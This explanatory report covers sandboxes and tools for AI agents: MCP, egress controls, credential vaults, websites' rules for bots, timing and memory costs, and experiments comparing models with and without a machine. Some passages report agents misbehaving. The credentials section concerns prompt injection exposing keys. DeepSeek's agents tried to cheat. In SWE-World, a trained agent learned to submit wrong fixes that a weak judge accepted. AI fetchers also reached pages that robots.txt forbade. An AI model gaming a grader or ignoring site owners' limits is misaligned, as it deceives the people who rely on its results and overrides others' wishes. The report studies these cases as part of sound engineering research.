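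A fixed collection is a set of documents that someone gathers once and leaves unchanged, with a program to search them. It suits experiments that compare two agents, since both can find the same pages, and reference works that rarely change. Repeatable results also require the same index and ranking program, and even then a model may write a different query on its second attempt. The larger drawback is that someone has to choose the documents in advance, so an agent can't find a statistics office's figures if that office's documents were left out.

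### Dictionaries, grammars and other language resources

The same choices arise when an agent needs help with a language. It might use a dictionary, a grammar, a corpus (a large collection of texts), a translation service or another model. Leading models translate well between major languages without these resources, which are more useful for languages with little text online or when a client insists on particular terms.

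The simplest way to supply a dictionary or grammar is to put it in the sandbox as a file, which the agent can search with ordinary shell commands. This works without a network and gives the same result every time. But the file has to be readable, and converting a scanned grammar to text may lose its accents and tables, which are often the parts that matter.

An agent working with a large corpus needs a search tool that returns a few relevant sentences, because the whole collection won't fit in the prompt. A translation service or a specialised model usually runs elsewhere and returns its output through a tool call. The provider maintains the system, but also receives the user's text and can change the system without notice. The output may also read smoothly when it is wrong, and an agent that barely knows the language being translated is unlikely to notice.

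Suppose a user wants "The children are reading two books" in Swahili. A current model should manage this unaided, but the procedure is the same for a language it knows poorly. The agent searches an English–Swahili dictionary and finds:

- *child*: mtoto, plural watoto
- *read*: -soma, which can also mean "study"
- *two*: mbili
- *book*: kitabu, plural vitabu

Putting these in English order gives "watoto soma mbili vitabu", which is wrong, so the agent searches the grammar for verbs and numbers. Swahili divides nouns into classes, and other words take prefixes that match the noun's class. With *watoto* as the subject, *soma* takes the prefix *wa-*, then *-na-* for the present tense, and becomes *wanasoma*. A number comes after its noun. *Mbili* is used for counting and with some other noun classes, but *vitabu* takes *viwili*. The result is "Watoto wanasoma vitabu viwili."

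The agent can then search a corpus for "vitabu viwili". Several examples from different writers would support the phrase, but finding none in a small corpus would be very weak evidence against it.

An agent translating in the other direction would need the grammar sooner. Searching the dictionary for *wanasoma* will probably fail because the entry is under *-soma*, so the agent has to know which prefixes to remove. It can find this in the grammar's section on verbs, which takes far fewer tokens to read than the whole book.

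### How an agent uses a tool through MCP

A publisher might refuse to hand over its dictionary as a file but agree to answer individual lookups, which it could offer through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the 28 July 2026 version of the standard, defines the messages between a client, usually part of the harness, and a server, the program that provides the tools.

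The client first sends a `tools/list` request. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. The dictionary server might offer a tool called `lookup_word` that requires a word and a language. The harness gives these definitions to the model, and the model decides whether to use the tool. If it does, the client sends a request like this:

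```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "lookup_word",
    "arguments": {"word": "two", "language": "Swahili"}
  }
}
```

A real request also includes an identifier, the protocol version and details about the client. The server checks the arguments, looks up the word and returns a result, which may contain text, images, audio, links or structured data. The harness then passes the result to the model.

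Sometimes the server can't complete a call. If the model misspells a language as "Swahilli", the server can return an error that lists the languages it supports, and the model can correct the call. An unknown tool name produces a different kind of error, which models are less likely to be able to fix. The server can also reply with a request for user input, such as a confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

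Older versions of MCP required the client and server to exchange setup messages first, and could keep a session open between calls. The new version drops both, according to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now contains what the server needs to process it, so a company can run many copies of a server and send each request to any of them. A server that must keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to include in later calls. The protocol's developers say this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier, but they give no measurements. The model also has to copy the identifier correctly. For servers that require a login, the specification recommends that the server check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the basket.

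Requests now also include the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a company's gateway can allow `lookup_word` and block `delete_entry` without reading the main message.

MCP is clearly in wide use. The developers report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main MCP software libraries, but this figure is a poor measure of how many people use MCP, because automated systems often download the same library repeatedly.

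A shell command is free text that runs in the sandbox, so the agent can start any program installed there, chain several together and save the output to a file without sending it through the model. With MCP, the agent can call only listed tools, but the server that runs them is often on another machine and has its own permissions. A call can match a tool's schema and still do harm, for example by deleting the wrong customer records.

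The specification therefore says that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. "Should" is weaker than "must" in this document, so a product can follow the standard without asking anyone to approve calls. The specification is stricter about a server's own labels for how its tools behave, which clients must not trust unless they already trust the server.

### Controlling what leaves the sandbox

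Traffic leaving a sandbox is called egress. The cautious way to control it is default denial, where the operator blocks all egress except to sites on an allowlist. Google Cloud's managed sandbox works this way. However, the agent can still do whatever the allowed sites permit, such as uploading files to a site that accepts them from anyone.

A proxy gives finer control because every request passes through it, so it can record, reject or redirect each one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how customers can run the sandbox themselves or rent it from another company while Anthropic continues to run the harness. With Cloudflare's sandboxes, for example, customers can use their own proxies to inspect and change outgoing requests. Anthropic also announced, as a research preview, tunnels for reaching MCP servers inside a private network. A small gateway in that network opens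 one outgoing connection, so the customer doesn't have to let incoming connections through its firewall.

Operators often make exceptions to a sandbox's network restrictions so that agents can install software packages. A package mirror is an internal copy of a public registry, so the sandbox needs to contact only the mirror, and the operator can hold back unchecked versions. Someone has to keep the mirror up to date, and an agent that needs an obscure package may not find it there. If the mirror fetches missing packages on request, it connects to the outside, and the operator has to secure the mirror as carefully as the sandbox.

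Snowflake's *Cloud Agents* describes how the company, which stores and analyses business data, runs each session of its CoCo agent in a separate container. By default, the container can reach Snowflake and a fixed list of package registries and related download sites, but not private registries or other websites. Requests to the listed sites are read-only, so the agent can install a package but not publish one.

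An account administrator can disable even these exceptions by setting `COCO_CLOUD_AGENTS_NON_SNOWFLAKE_EGRESS_DISABLED` to `TRUE`. The setting applies to the whole account and is `FALSE` by default.

In the solar task, the default rules would let CoCo install a charting library but not download the table, because the statistics office isn't on the list. With the egress switch on, it couldn't install the library either. If an administrator has turned on web search, which is a separate account-level setting, the agent might still find the figures that way. Snowflake describes the egress switch as covering traffic from the sandbox, so an administrator who wants to cut off all outside information should presumably check both settings.

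Snowflake's default seems reasonable for ordinary programming, where an agent without packages would be of little use. A bank analysing confidential accounts might prefer the stricter setting and accept that some tasks will fail.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

In Anthropic's original single-container design, a successful prompt injection could expose the credentials stored in the container. Keys with fewer permissions would have limited the damage, but Anthropic preferred not to rely on them because that meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited key. Its engineers instead designed two ways to keep credentials out of the agent's reach.

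When Anthropic's service sets up a sandbox, it uses a code repository's access token to copy the code in, then configures Git, the program that tracks changes to code, to use that token. Claude can then fetch new changes and send its own back without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain how it hides the token from other programs in the sandbox, even though Git has to use it there, so outsiders can't judge how strong this protection is.

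For other services, Anthropic keeps the credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls an MCP tool, the request goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses the token to find the credential in the vault, calls the service and returns the result. Neither Claude nor the harness receives the credential.

Binding access to a repository is simple when the agent needs one known resource. The vault is more flexible because the same proxy can serve a calendar, a database and a ticketing system. But it also puts many keys in one place, so a flaw in the vault or proxy could affect more than one service.

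Google Cloud and Cursor use related methods. When a customer attaches stored files to a sandbox, Google Cloud supplies a token that works only for the chosen directories. It sends MCP credentials only to the servers the customer has configured. Cursor lets customers run an MCP server inside the agent's virtual machine or connect to one over HTTP. A server inside the machine exposes its settings, and any keys in them, to the agent. Cursor recommends HTTP because its own systems then pass on the calls and the credentials never enter the machine.

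### Websites' rules for agents

Even with an open network and the right key, an agent can't use a website that blocks it. For decades, site owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to avoid certain pages. Cloudflare notes that the formal standard makes compliance voluntary and does not treat the file as access control.

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a person asks an assistant to open a page. OpenAI says its rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, the program that makes these visits, because users initiate them. Perplexity and Google take much the same position, while Anthropic says its bots obey the file, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). OpenAI's argument has some merit, since a person could open the same page in a browser. But a publisher that depends on advertising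 loses revenue if the assistant reads the article and the person never visits.

The 15% comes from TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, which PPC Land took from Search Engine Journal. ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. TollBit counts every request to a forbidden page as a bypass, whatever the operator's stated policy. It also sells monitoring and licensing to publishers, so it benefits when they worry about bots. The figures aren't a fair ranking of the companies either, because only 9% of European sites disallowed Anthropic's fetcher, which gave it few chances to break the rules.

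Site owners can ask agents to stay away, or they can block them through their network provider. Cloudflare, which says it serves more than 20% of web domains, added separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents in July 2026. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, announced that from 15 September, domains new to Cloudflare would by default block agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements but still allow search crawlers. Owners could change any of these settings. *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*, by Lacsina, reported the new rules on the day they were due to begin. The default would not affect a statistics office's site if it had no advertisements, but it might block agents from reading a newspaper article about the office's figures.

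Blocking an agent can be unfair to its users, because thousands of people may share it. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites gained a way in November to act against a single account behind a shared agent. They use a hashed user ID, a scrambled identifier that distinguishes one user from another. A coalition of unnamed members is also taking the question of agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

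In March 2026 Amazon won a court order barring Perplexity's AI agent from operating inside Amazon accounts. A federal appeals court overturned the order on 4 August in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Rijo explains that the court treated the agent as a tool, so under US and Californian computer-crime law the person using it was the one accessing Amazon's computers. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

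The case went back to the lower court, and Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. The ruling also depended on how the Comet browser works: it runs on the user's computer and contacts Amazon from there, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and return instructions. An agent whose browser runs in a data centre contacts the shop from its provider's machine, so a court might reach a different conclusion about who is gaining access.

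## Measurements of time, memory and cost

An agent's user has to wait while the machine starts, the commands run and the model replies, and the machine costs money the whole time. Several research teams measured these delays and costs in 2026, mostly on programming tasks. Their results can look contradictory because the teams gave the agents different work and measured time in different ways.

### Where the time goes

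In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed Claude Code on tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of problems from real software projects. They ran 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor and repeated 33 of them with Claude Haiku 4.5, which runs on Anthropic's servers. All 144 runs used the same machine, with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, and each had its own container with no resource limits. The average run took 10.8 minutes with GLM and 5.8 with Haiku.

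| Part of the task | Share of total time |
|---|---|
| Starting the container and the agent | 31–48% |
| Running tools | 13–24% |
| Waiting for the model | 40–45% |

The two ends of each range appear to be the averages for the two models. Start-up and tools together took 55% to 60% of the time, so even if the model replied instantly, the user would wait more than half as long as before.

Podman, the container software, spent most of the start-up time adjusting the ownership of the files in each image. This step takes longer for large images, and the images in the study averaged 3.5 GB. A provider with different software or smaller images could avoid much of the delay, so the start-up share doesn't apply to agents in general. The share could also be higher elsewhere, since Zheng and colleagues left out the time needed to download an image.

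A machine that has started may not be ready for work. *Readie* (2026) measured how long a new sandbox took to load Python packages that were already on its disk. Loading took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds, and more than half of that time was spent translating the packages into the form Python executes. Restoring a snapshot with the packages already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. The snapshot only helps if the provider correctly guesses which packages the agent will need.

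Once the agents were working, they spent most of their tool time in the shell, largely running the project's tests. Tests took 73% of shell time with Haiku and 45% with GLM, while installing packages took about 10%. The share of time spent on tools varied by task, from 0% to 86%, excluding start-up. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds because the agent chose a different solution each time.

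### Why another study found less than 4%

By contrast, *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* reports that running commands in its sandbox system, LLM-in-Sandbox, took only 1.9% to 3.5% of total time for the four models timed.

The figures differ partly because the 55% to 60% in *AgentCgroup* includes start-up, whereas the LLM-in-Sandbox figure covers only command execution. Without start-up, tools took an average of 20% of the time with Haiku and 35% with GLM, which is still more than five times the LLM-in-Sandbox share.

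The tasks also differed. The LLM-in-Sandbox agents answered questions about mathematics, science and long documents, which often takes only a short script or a text search. Claude Code repaired software and had to run whole test suites.

LLM-in-Sandbox ran its models on a single server that handled 64 questions at a time. Each reply presumably took longer than it would have on a less busy server, which would make commands a smaller share of the total time even if they ran at the same speed.

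Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, provide a way to test this explanation. They used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the same 24-core cloud machine for three kinds of work:

| Type of agent | Time spent on local tools | Where most of the other time went |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering from a local document collection | 62% | Model |
| Web search | 10.5% | Web services (49%) and model |
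| Coding | 39% | Model |

The local share varied about six-fold while the model and machine stayed the same, so the type of task alone can explain a large difference. The coding figure is close to the 35% that Zheng and colleagues measured with GLM after start-up.

Choi and colleagues then replayed recorded runs with the model's replies taking three times as long. With at least four processor cores, the coding tasks took 2.3 to 2.6 times as long in total, so the commands' share of the time must have fallen. Slow replies probably don't explain the whole gap, though. If commands take 39% of the time and the model 61%, the model would have to take about 18 times as long to reduce the commands' share to 3.5%. Lighter commands are therefore probably an important cause too. Choi and colleagues didn't run the LLM-in-Sandbox tasks, so we don't know exactly how much each cause contributes.

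By the same arithmetic, if the model replied ten times faster, the coding task would take 45% of its original time. Commands would make up about 86% of that remaining time, so any further improvement would have to come mostly from the machine.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, also found that the share of time taken by tools varied widely, from 13% to 48% across three harnesses and several sets of tasks. The harness itself took up to 9%.

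### How many agents fit on one machine

In the *AgentCgroup* runs, memory was a tighter limit than processing power. On average, the agents used less than a seventh of one processor core. Each container used about 185 MB of memory when nearly idle, mostly for Claude Code itself. Tests and installations raised this for a second or two at a time, and the highest peaks were between 2 and 4 GB.

A cautious provider might reserve enough memory for every agent to reach its peak. On a host with 128 GB, that gives:

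- 128 GB ÷ 4 GB per agent = 32 agents
- 128 GB ÷ 2 GB per agent = 64 agents

But 64 agents that are all waiting for the model need only 64 × 185 MB, or about 12 GB, which would leave more than 90% of the host's memory unused. As Choi and colleagues point out, the range of 32 to 64 agents is an estimate from single runs, and Zheng and colleagues didn't load a machine with that many.

One task, on a medical-imaging library, shows why a fixed limit works badly. Its memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. If the provider sets the limit at the peak, the agent uses only 6.5% of its allowance on average. If the provider sets the limit near the average, the kernel stops a program as soon as the tests need more. With the harness in the same container, that can also destroy the agent's working history. A restarted agent may try a different solution and need a different amount of memory.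 (The loss is smaller in a design such as Anthropic's Managed Agents, which keeps the harness and the session log elsewhere.)

An intermediate limit, such as 2 GB, would still stop this task and waste memory on most others. The smallest peak memory use in the study was 197 MB. A provider also could not easily predict a task's peak from the conversation, because the number of exchanges with the model was almost unrelated to peak memory use.

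Alternatively, the provider can overcommit memory, promising the agents more in total than the host has and relying on their peaks coming at different times. Suppose each of 64 agents needs 4 GB for 2% of the time and 185 MB otherwise. On average, only one or two are at their peak, and the 64 agents use about 17 GB in total. The host runs out only if more than 30 peak at once. This would almost never happen with unrelated agents, but it might with agents in a training batch, because they start together and may all run their tests at the same time.

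Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to control memory separately for each tool call. Their system slows down less important calls when memory is short, and stops one only as a last resort. The agent can say in advance whether a command will need a lot of memory. If the command fails, the agent gets an explanation and can try something smaller. In a test, three recorded runs needed a total of 1,233 MB on a machine with 1,100 MB available. The kernel killed one run without the system and none with it. The test was very small, and the recordings played at 50 times their original speed.

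*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) later rebuilt the AgentCgroup controller and had less success with it. With up to 400 sandboxes sharing 56 processor cores, only 52% to 84% of tool calls finished within 10% of their normal time, depending on the tasks and the model. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing system, but their test was much larger than the original. Their system delays each tool call until the host has room for it, and the agent can't tell this delay from a slow model reply. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls an hour as a host that reserved each agent's full allowance, with similar timing for each call. Steady timing matters most when an agent is trying to make a program faster, because a crowded host can make an improvement look like a slowdown.

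Processor capacity or disk speed can become the limit before memory does. When Choi and colleagues increased the request rate, the question-answering agents ran out of processor capacity at one request a second, and one set of coding tasks had reached the disk's maximum write speed by half a request a second. Their coding containers also used much less memory than Zheng's, with average peaks of 9 to 156 MB, partly because the harness ran in a different container.

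To relieve a bottleneck, Choi and colleagues limited the number of simultaneous tool calls to the number of processor cores. Question answering became 3.2 times faster on average, but software repair became 2.8 times slower because the time calls spent waiting in the queue exceeded the time they saved by having a core to themselves.

### Idle memory and dead memory

Overcommitment works better if the host can take back memory that an agent isn't using. This is difficult when the harness and its tools run together inside a microVM. The harness's memory is idle while it waits for the model, but the harness will need the contents when the reply arrives, whereas nothing will read a test program's memory after the program finishes.

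The host can't distinguish idle data, which the harness still needs, from dead data, which is no longer needed. It mainly records how recently the microVM used each block of memory, and neither kind has been used for a while. Moving both to disk wastes time saving dead data, but discarding both would crash the harness. The host could instead reduce the microVM's memory, but then the next test might not have enough. Even if the microVM reports which memory is free, idle and dead data are often mixed within the 2 MB blocks that the host handles whole when it can.

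The harness has the missing information, since it sends the requests to the model and starts the tools. Wu, Liao and Gu (2026), in *Tide*, describe a way to pass it to the host:

1. A small program called Anchor starts the harness in its own region of memory. From then on, Anchor sends the harness's requests to the model and launches its tools.
2. While the harness waits, Anchor pauses it and tells the host to move its region to disk. Anchor first waits a moment in case the reply comes quickly, and checks that no other agent in the same harness is still working.
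3. When the model finishes reasoning and is about to give its answer, Anchor tells the host to load the region back into memory.
4. If the model requests a command, Anchor runs it in a new region. Very short commands, such as listing a folder, skip this step.
5. When the command ends, Anchor keeps its output and tells the host to discard the region without saving it.

Wu and colleagues tested Tide on six tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of jobs for agents to do through a shell. They replayed one recorded run of each task for each of three harnesses:

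| Harness | Reduction in memory use | Increase in harness time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% | 5.1% |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% | 1.1% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 1.9% |

Memory use here means the amount of memory multiplied by how long the agent held it. Cutting it by a third or more would be worth a few per cent of extra time to most providers. But the percentages leave out memory already in use when each replay began, so the saving as a share of the whole microVM is smaller. With only six tasks and one recording of each, it is also hard to tell how much the results would vary.

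The tools in these tasks needed little memory, so the experiment mainly shows the benefit of moving an idle harness to disk. It hardly tests what happens after a command that needs several gigabytes. A provider that runs the harness outside the sandbox would gain less from Tide.

### Avoiding heavy environments

Two teams tried to train programming agents without storing and starting a container image for every task.

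*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs tasks without containers, using some of the Linux features that containers rely on. Each task gets a private folder, and its processes get their own view of the file system, in which that folder looks like the whole disk. The system unpacks the task's Python packages from a compressed archive, so it doesn't need a complete container image.

This cut the average time to prepare an environment from about 89 seconds to 24. Storage fell from 295 GB to 13.5 GB for SWE-smith, a set of 50,000 programming tasks, and from 605 GB to 89 GB for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Models trained this way scored about as well as those trained in containers. The smaller of the two main models reached 9.2%, compared with 8.6% in containers, and the larger reached 11.8%, compared with 12.4%.

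The system's main drawback is weaker isolation, and Yuan and colleagues say it is less suitable for untrusted or malicious code. Isolation matters even in a private training run, since DeepSeek reports that its agents often crashed their environments or tried to cheat. The system also works only on Linux and mainly suits Python projects. Yuan and colleagues kept only the SWE-smith tasks that worked with the default installation commands, about 20,000 in all.

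With 256 environments running at once on a single machine, preparation was only slightly faster than with containers (116 seconds against 124), and a complete attempt was slower (551 seconds against 431). Spreading the same load over two machines cut preparation to 21 seconds, compared with 114 seconds for containers.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids running most programs. The agent still reads, searches and edits real files in a simple sandbox, which uses few computing resources. When the agent tries to run a program, a language model predicts what the program would print. When the agent submits its fix, another model predicts the test results and marks the fix as passing or failing.

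These predictions are good but not reliable. An agent using MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it got real feedback as it worked, and 60.2% with the best predicted feedback. The best version of the judging model agreed with the real tests 77% of the time.

Prediction worked better as a source of training examples. A model trained on 5,700 runs with predicted feedback scored 52.2%, and one trained on the same number of runs in real containers scored 51.4%. Sun and colleagues had filtered out runs that looked unsuccessful, which may be why errors in the predicted feedback did so little harm.

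The lost accuracy is more dangerous in reinforcement learning, where the agent can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues used a model that judged fixes without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the agent began submitting short, wrong fixes that the judge accepted. Training remained stable with a judge that reasoned before deciding.

SWE-World also gives both of its predicting models the correct fix as a reference, although the agent never sees it. This is fine for training on old bugs whose solutions are known. It makes the highest reported score, 68.2%, less impressive, because the judge chose the best of eight attempts and would have to do so without a correct fix for reference on a new bug. The method does not necessarily save money either, because it replaces ordinary processors with large models on graphics processors, and Sun and colleagues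 needed real containers to collect the training data for those models.

### Prices of machines, searches and models

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists a fee of $0.08 per hour for a running Managed Agents session, plus the charge for tokens. In March 2026, Anthropic's pricing page listed web searches at $10 per 1,000, or one cent each, plus the tokens needed to process the results. Excluding tokens, one search therefore cost as much as seven and a half minutes of a running session. Code execution as a separate tool cost $0.05 per container-hour after 50 free hours a day.

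These prices give a rough estimate of the solar chart's cost. Suppose the prompt grows to 20,000 tokens over the seven model calls, the model writes 2,000 tokens, and the session runs for three minutes. The model charge below uses the list prices for Claude Opus 5.5 in *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test in which agents answer questions from scanned financial records.

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
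| Model | 15 cents |
| One web search | 1 cent |
| Three minutes of session time | 0.4 cents |

Session time would also have added little to the cost of real runs. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 worked for 24.9 hours over about 210 attempts, with model charges of $327.91. Anthropic's hourly rate for session time would have added about $2. GPT-6.1 Sol worked for 44.4 hours and cost $129.51, so the same rate would have added less than 3%.

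Most of the Opus charge came from handling the agent's growing history. An average attempt cost $1.56, and about $1.20 of that paid for storing the prompt in the provider's cache and reading it back on later calls. Shorter tool results can therefore save more money than a cheaper machine.

Computing hardware can account for a large share of the cost when agents need powerful machines. Li and colleagues calculated the full cost of running three OpenAI models at their highest effort setting on Terminal-Bench 4.0, excluding tasks that needed a graphics processor. Processor time and memory made up 16.4% of the total for GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% for GPT-6 Luna. The Terminal-Bench tasks in their other experiments specified 2 to 16 processor cores each, many more than most short errands need.

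The machine's share of the cost may rise further. Li and colleagues found that the lowest price among models scoring at least 50% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench fell from $4.50 per million tokens for models released in November 2025 to $0.111 for those released in July 2026. Amazon's machine prices barely changed. The comparison uses only the cheapest model in each group, so many customers will have seen a smaller fall.

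Suspending an idle sandbox between tool calls can cost more than leaving it on. Park and colleagues estimated the cost from recorded tool calls and the 2026 prices of AWS Lambda MicroVMs, a service that can save a machine and restore it later. Suspending the machine after every tool call reduced the charge for machine time by 65%, but the fees for saving and restoring it raised the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on. Suspension makes more sense for long waits, such as waiting overnight for a person's approval.

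## Experiments on what a computer and search add

A model with a computer may answer better because it can calculate, look things up, or spend longer on the question. To find out, researchers give the same model the same questions with and without the tool. Gains and losses in this section are in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

### Seven models with and without a machine

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* reports the broadest comparison of this kind, the LLM-in-Sandbox experiment of January 2026. Seven models answered questions in six fields other than programming. Each model first answered directly, without tools, then answered the same questions using a basic container with Python, a few scientific libraries and internet access. With the container, it could take up to 100 turns and had to install any other software itself.

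The questions came from existing tests: 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, 650 in physics, 450 in chemistry, 500 in biomedicine, 100 about sets of long documents, and 300 writing tasks with precise rules, which test how well a model follows instructions. This table shows how much each score changed when the model had the machine:

| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instructions |
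|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

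The first six models did better with the machine in 32 of their 36 comparisons, but GPT-5's score fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine, and MiniMax-M2's fell from 73.0% to 61.3% at following instructions. In biomedicine the six models did slightly worse on average with the machine. The researchers therefore overstate their results when they write that strong models achieved "consistent performance gains across all evaluated domains". The claim is also partly circular, because the paper at one point defines a strong model as one that does better with the machine.

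Some of the small changes are probably due to chance. GPT-5's gain in chemistry is about two questions out of 450. Its loss in biomedicine is 34 questions out of 500, which is harder to attribute to chance. In mathematics, each model tried every problem 16 times, which makes the average more reliable, but GPT-5's gain is still equivalent to only about three more problems out of 30.

The larger gains make sense given what the models did. In mathematics, they ran numerical calculations about 43 times in every 100 turns. One writing task asked for three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common, which is very hard to do by eye. One model wrote a program that counted characters, combined sentence templates and found 363 sets that followed the rules. In a chemistry task that gave only the names of compounds, a model installed a program that turns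 names into molecular structures.

The models took the fewest turns in biomedicine, 6.5 on average, and the researchers conclude that the models didn't make full use of the machine. They may also have taken few turns because these questions test medical knowledge and judgement, where calculation is little help.

Working for longer explains at most part of the models' gains. Kimi-K2 gained 4.2 points with the machine while using fewer tokens (14,900 instead of 25,700), which suggests that running a program can replace a lot of written reasoning. Qwen3-Coder used about four times as many tokens per mathematics problem with the machine as without it, so the extra tokens may explain part of its gain.

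### Long documents as files

In the main experiment on long documents, models without the machine had the documents in the prompt, and models with it had them as files. The researchers then tested models that had the machine but still had the documents in the prompt.

| Model | No machine, in prompt | Machine, in prompt | Machine, as files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.5 | 11.9 | 61.8 |
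| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8 | 16.8 | 63.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 60.3 | 51.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 24.6 | 30.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Average | 47.6 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

Claude scored 60.5% without a machine. With one, it scored 61.8% when the documents were files and 11.9% when they were in the prompt. The machine and files together therefore gained Claude only 1.3 points, and most of the gap between files and prompt came from Claude's low score when it had the machine but the documents were in the prompt. On average, files beat the prompt by 14 points when both groups had the machine, but beat the ordinary method, without a machine, by only two.

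The experiment shows that combining a long prompt with a machine can hurt a model's performance. The likely cause is a limit on length. The document sets averaged about 100,000 tokens, and in the sandbox the prompt, the model's replies and the tool results together could not exceed 131,072. That left about 31,000 tokens for all the work, although Claude's settings allowed it up to 60,000 for reasoning alone. Without the machine, the limit applied only to the reply. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it can't be the full one, because GPT-5 did no worse under the same limit. Three of the seven models did better with the machine when the documents were in the prompt than when they were files.

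The clearer benefit of files is that they save tokens, because a model can read just the parts it needs. Four models used far fewer tokens to answer the long-document questions with files. Qwen3-Coder's average fell from about 103,000 to 13,000, and DeepSeek's from 90,000 to 25,000.

Across all six fields, these four models used 16% to 51% fewer tokens with the machine than without it. This saving comes entirely from the long documents. In the other five fields combined, MiniMax and Kimi used about 1.2 times as many tokens with the machine, DeepSeek 2.4 times, and Qwen3-Coder almost six times. A company whose users mostly ask short questions would therefore probably pay more with the machine. The totals appear to count each token once, but providers charge for the history again on every turn.

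### Why the weakest model did worse, and how training helped

Qwen3-4B is by far the smallest of the seven models, with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its mathematics score fell from 46.0% without the machine to 32.5% with it. It took 23.7 turns per task on average, nearly twice as many as the other models, but seldom did anything useful with them, and the researchers describe it as wandering around the machine. In every 100 turns, it worked with files about 3 times, compared with 21 for the others, and ran calculations about 3 times, compared with 12 or 13.

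They then trained it by reinforcement learning inside the sandbox. The tasks were ordinary questions about encyclopaedia articles, fiction, news and similar texts, and none of the material came from the six tests. The texts were in files, sometimes among unrelated ones, so the model had to find the right file before it could answer. It earned a reward only for the final answer. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same kind of tasks, given as plain text with no machine.

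| Field | Before training, with machine | After text-only training, with machine | After sandbox training, with machine | After sandbox training, no machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 32.5 | 33.1 | 53.3 | 51.0 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 26.0 | 30.3 | 23.0 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 | 50.4 | 63.3 | 57.8 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 14.1 | 17.6 | 10.6 |
| Instructions | 29.0 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 33.7 |

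(These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives slightly different ones for biomedicine and instructions.)

After sandbox training, the small model did better with the machine than without it in all six fields, and it needed 7 turns per task instead of 23.7. Its mathematics score with the machine rose by 20.8 points. Text-only training barely changed that score, so most of the gain came from practice with the machine rather than from extra training in general. When the model worked without the machine, sandbox training still raised its mathematics score from 46.0% to 51.0% and led it to check its own work more often in its written answers.

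The location of the texts also mattered. A copy trained in the sandbox with the texts in its prompt, rather than in files, scored 37.7% in mathematics. A model can answer questions about texts in its prompt without using the sandbox, so it presumably gets less practice with it. A copy trained on mathematics problems in the sandbox scored 51.0% in mathematics and 60.0% in chemistry, almost as good as training with files.

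Sandbox training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, only from 11.2% to 12.8%, the same gain as text-only training. Qwen3-Coder, which could already use the machine well, gained 12.2 points on long documents from the same sandbox training but lost 2.3 points on following instructions. The training seems to help most where a model has not yet learned to look for information in files.

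### The same questions with and without search

LLM-in-Sandbox can't show what internet access contributed, because the machine always had it. Other experiments varied search and kept the rest of the set-up roughly the same.

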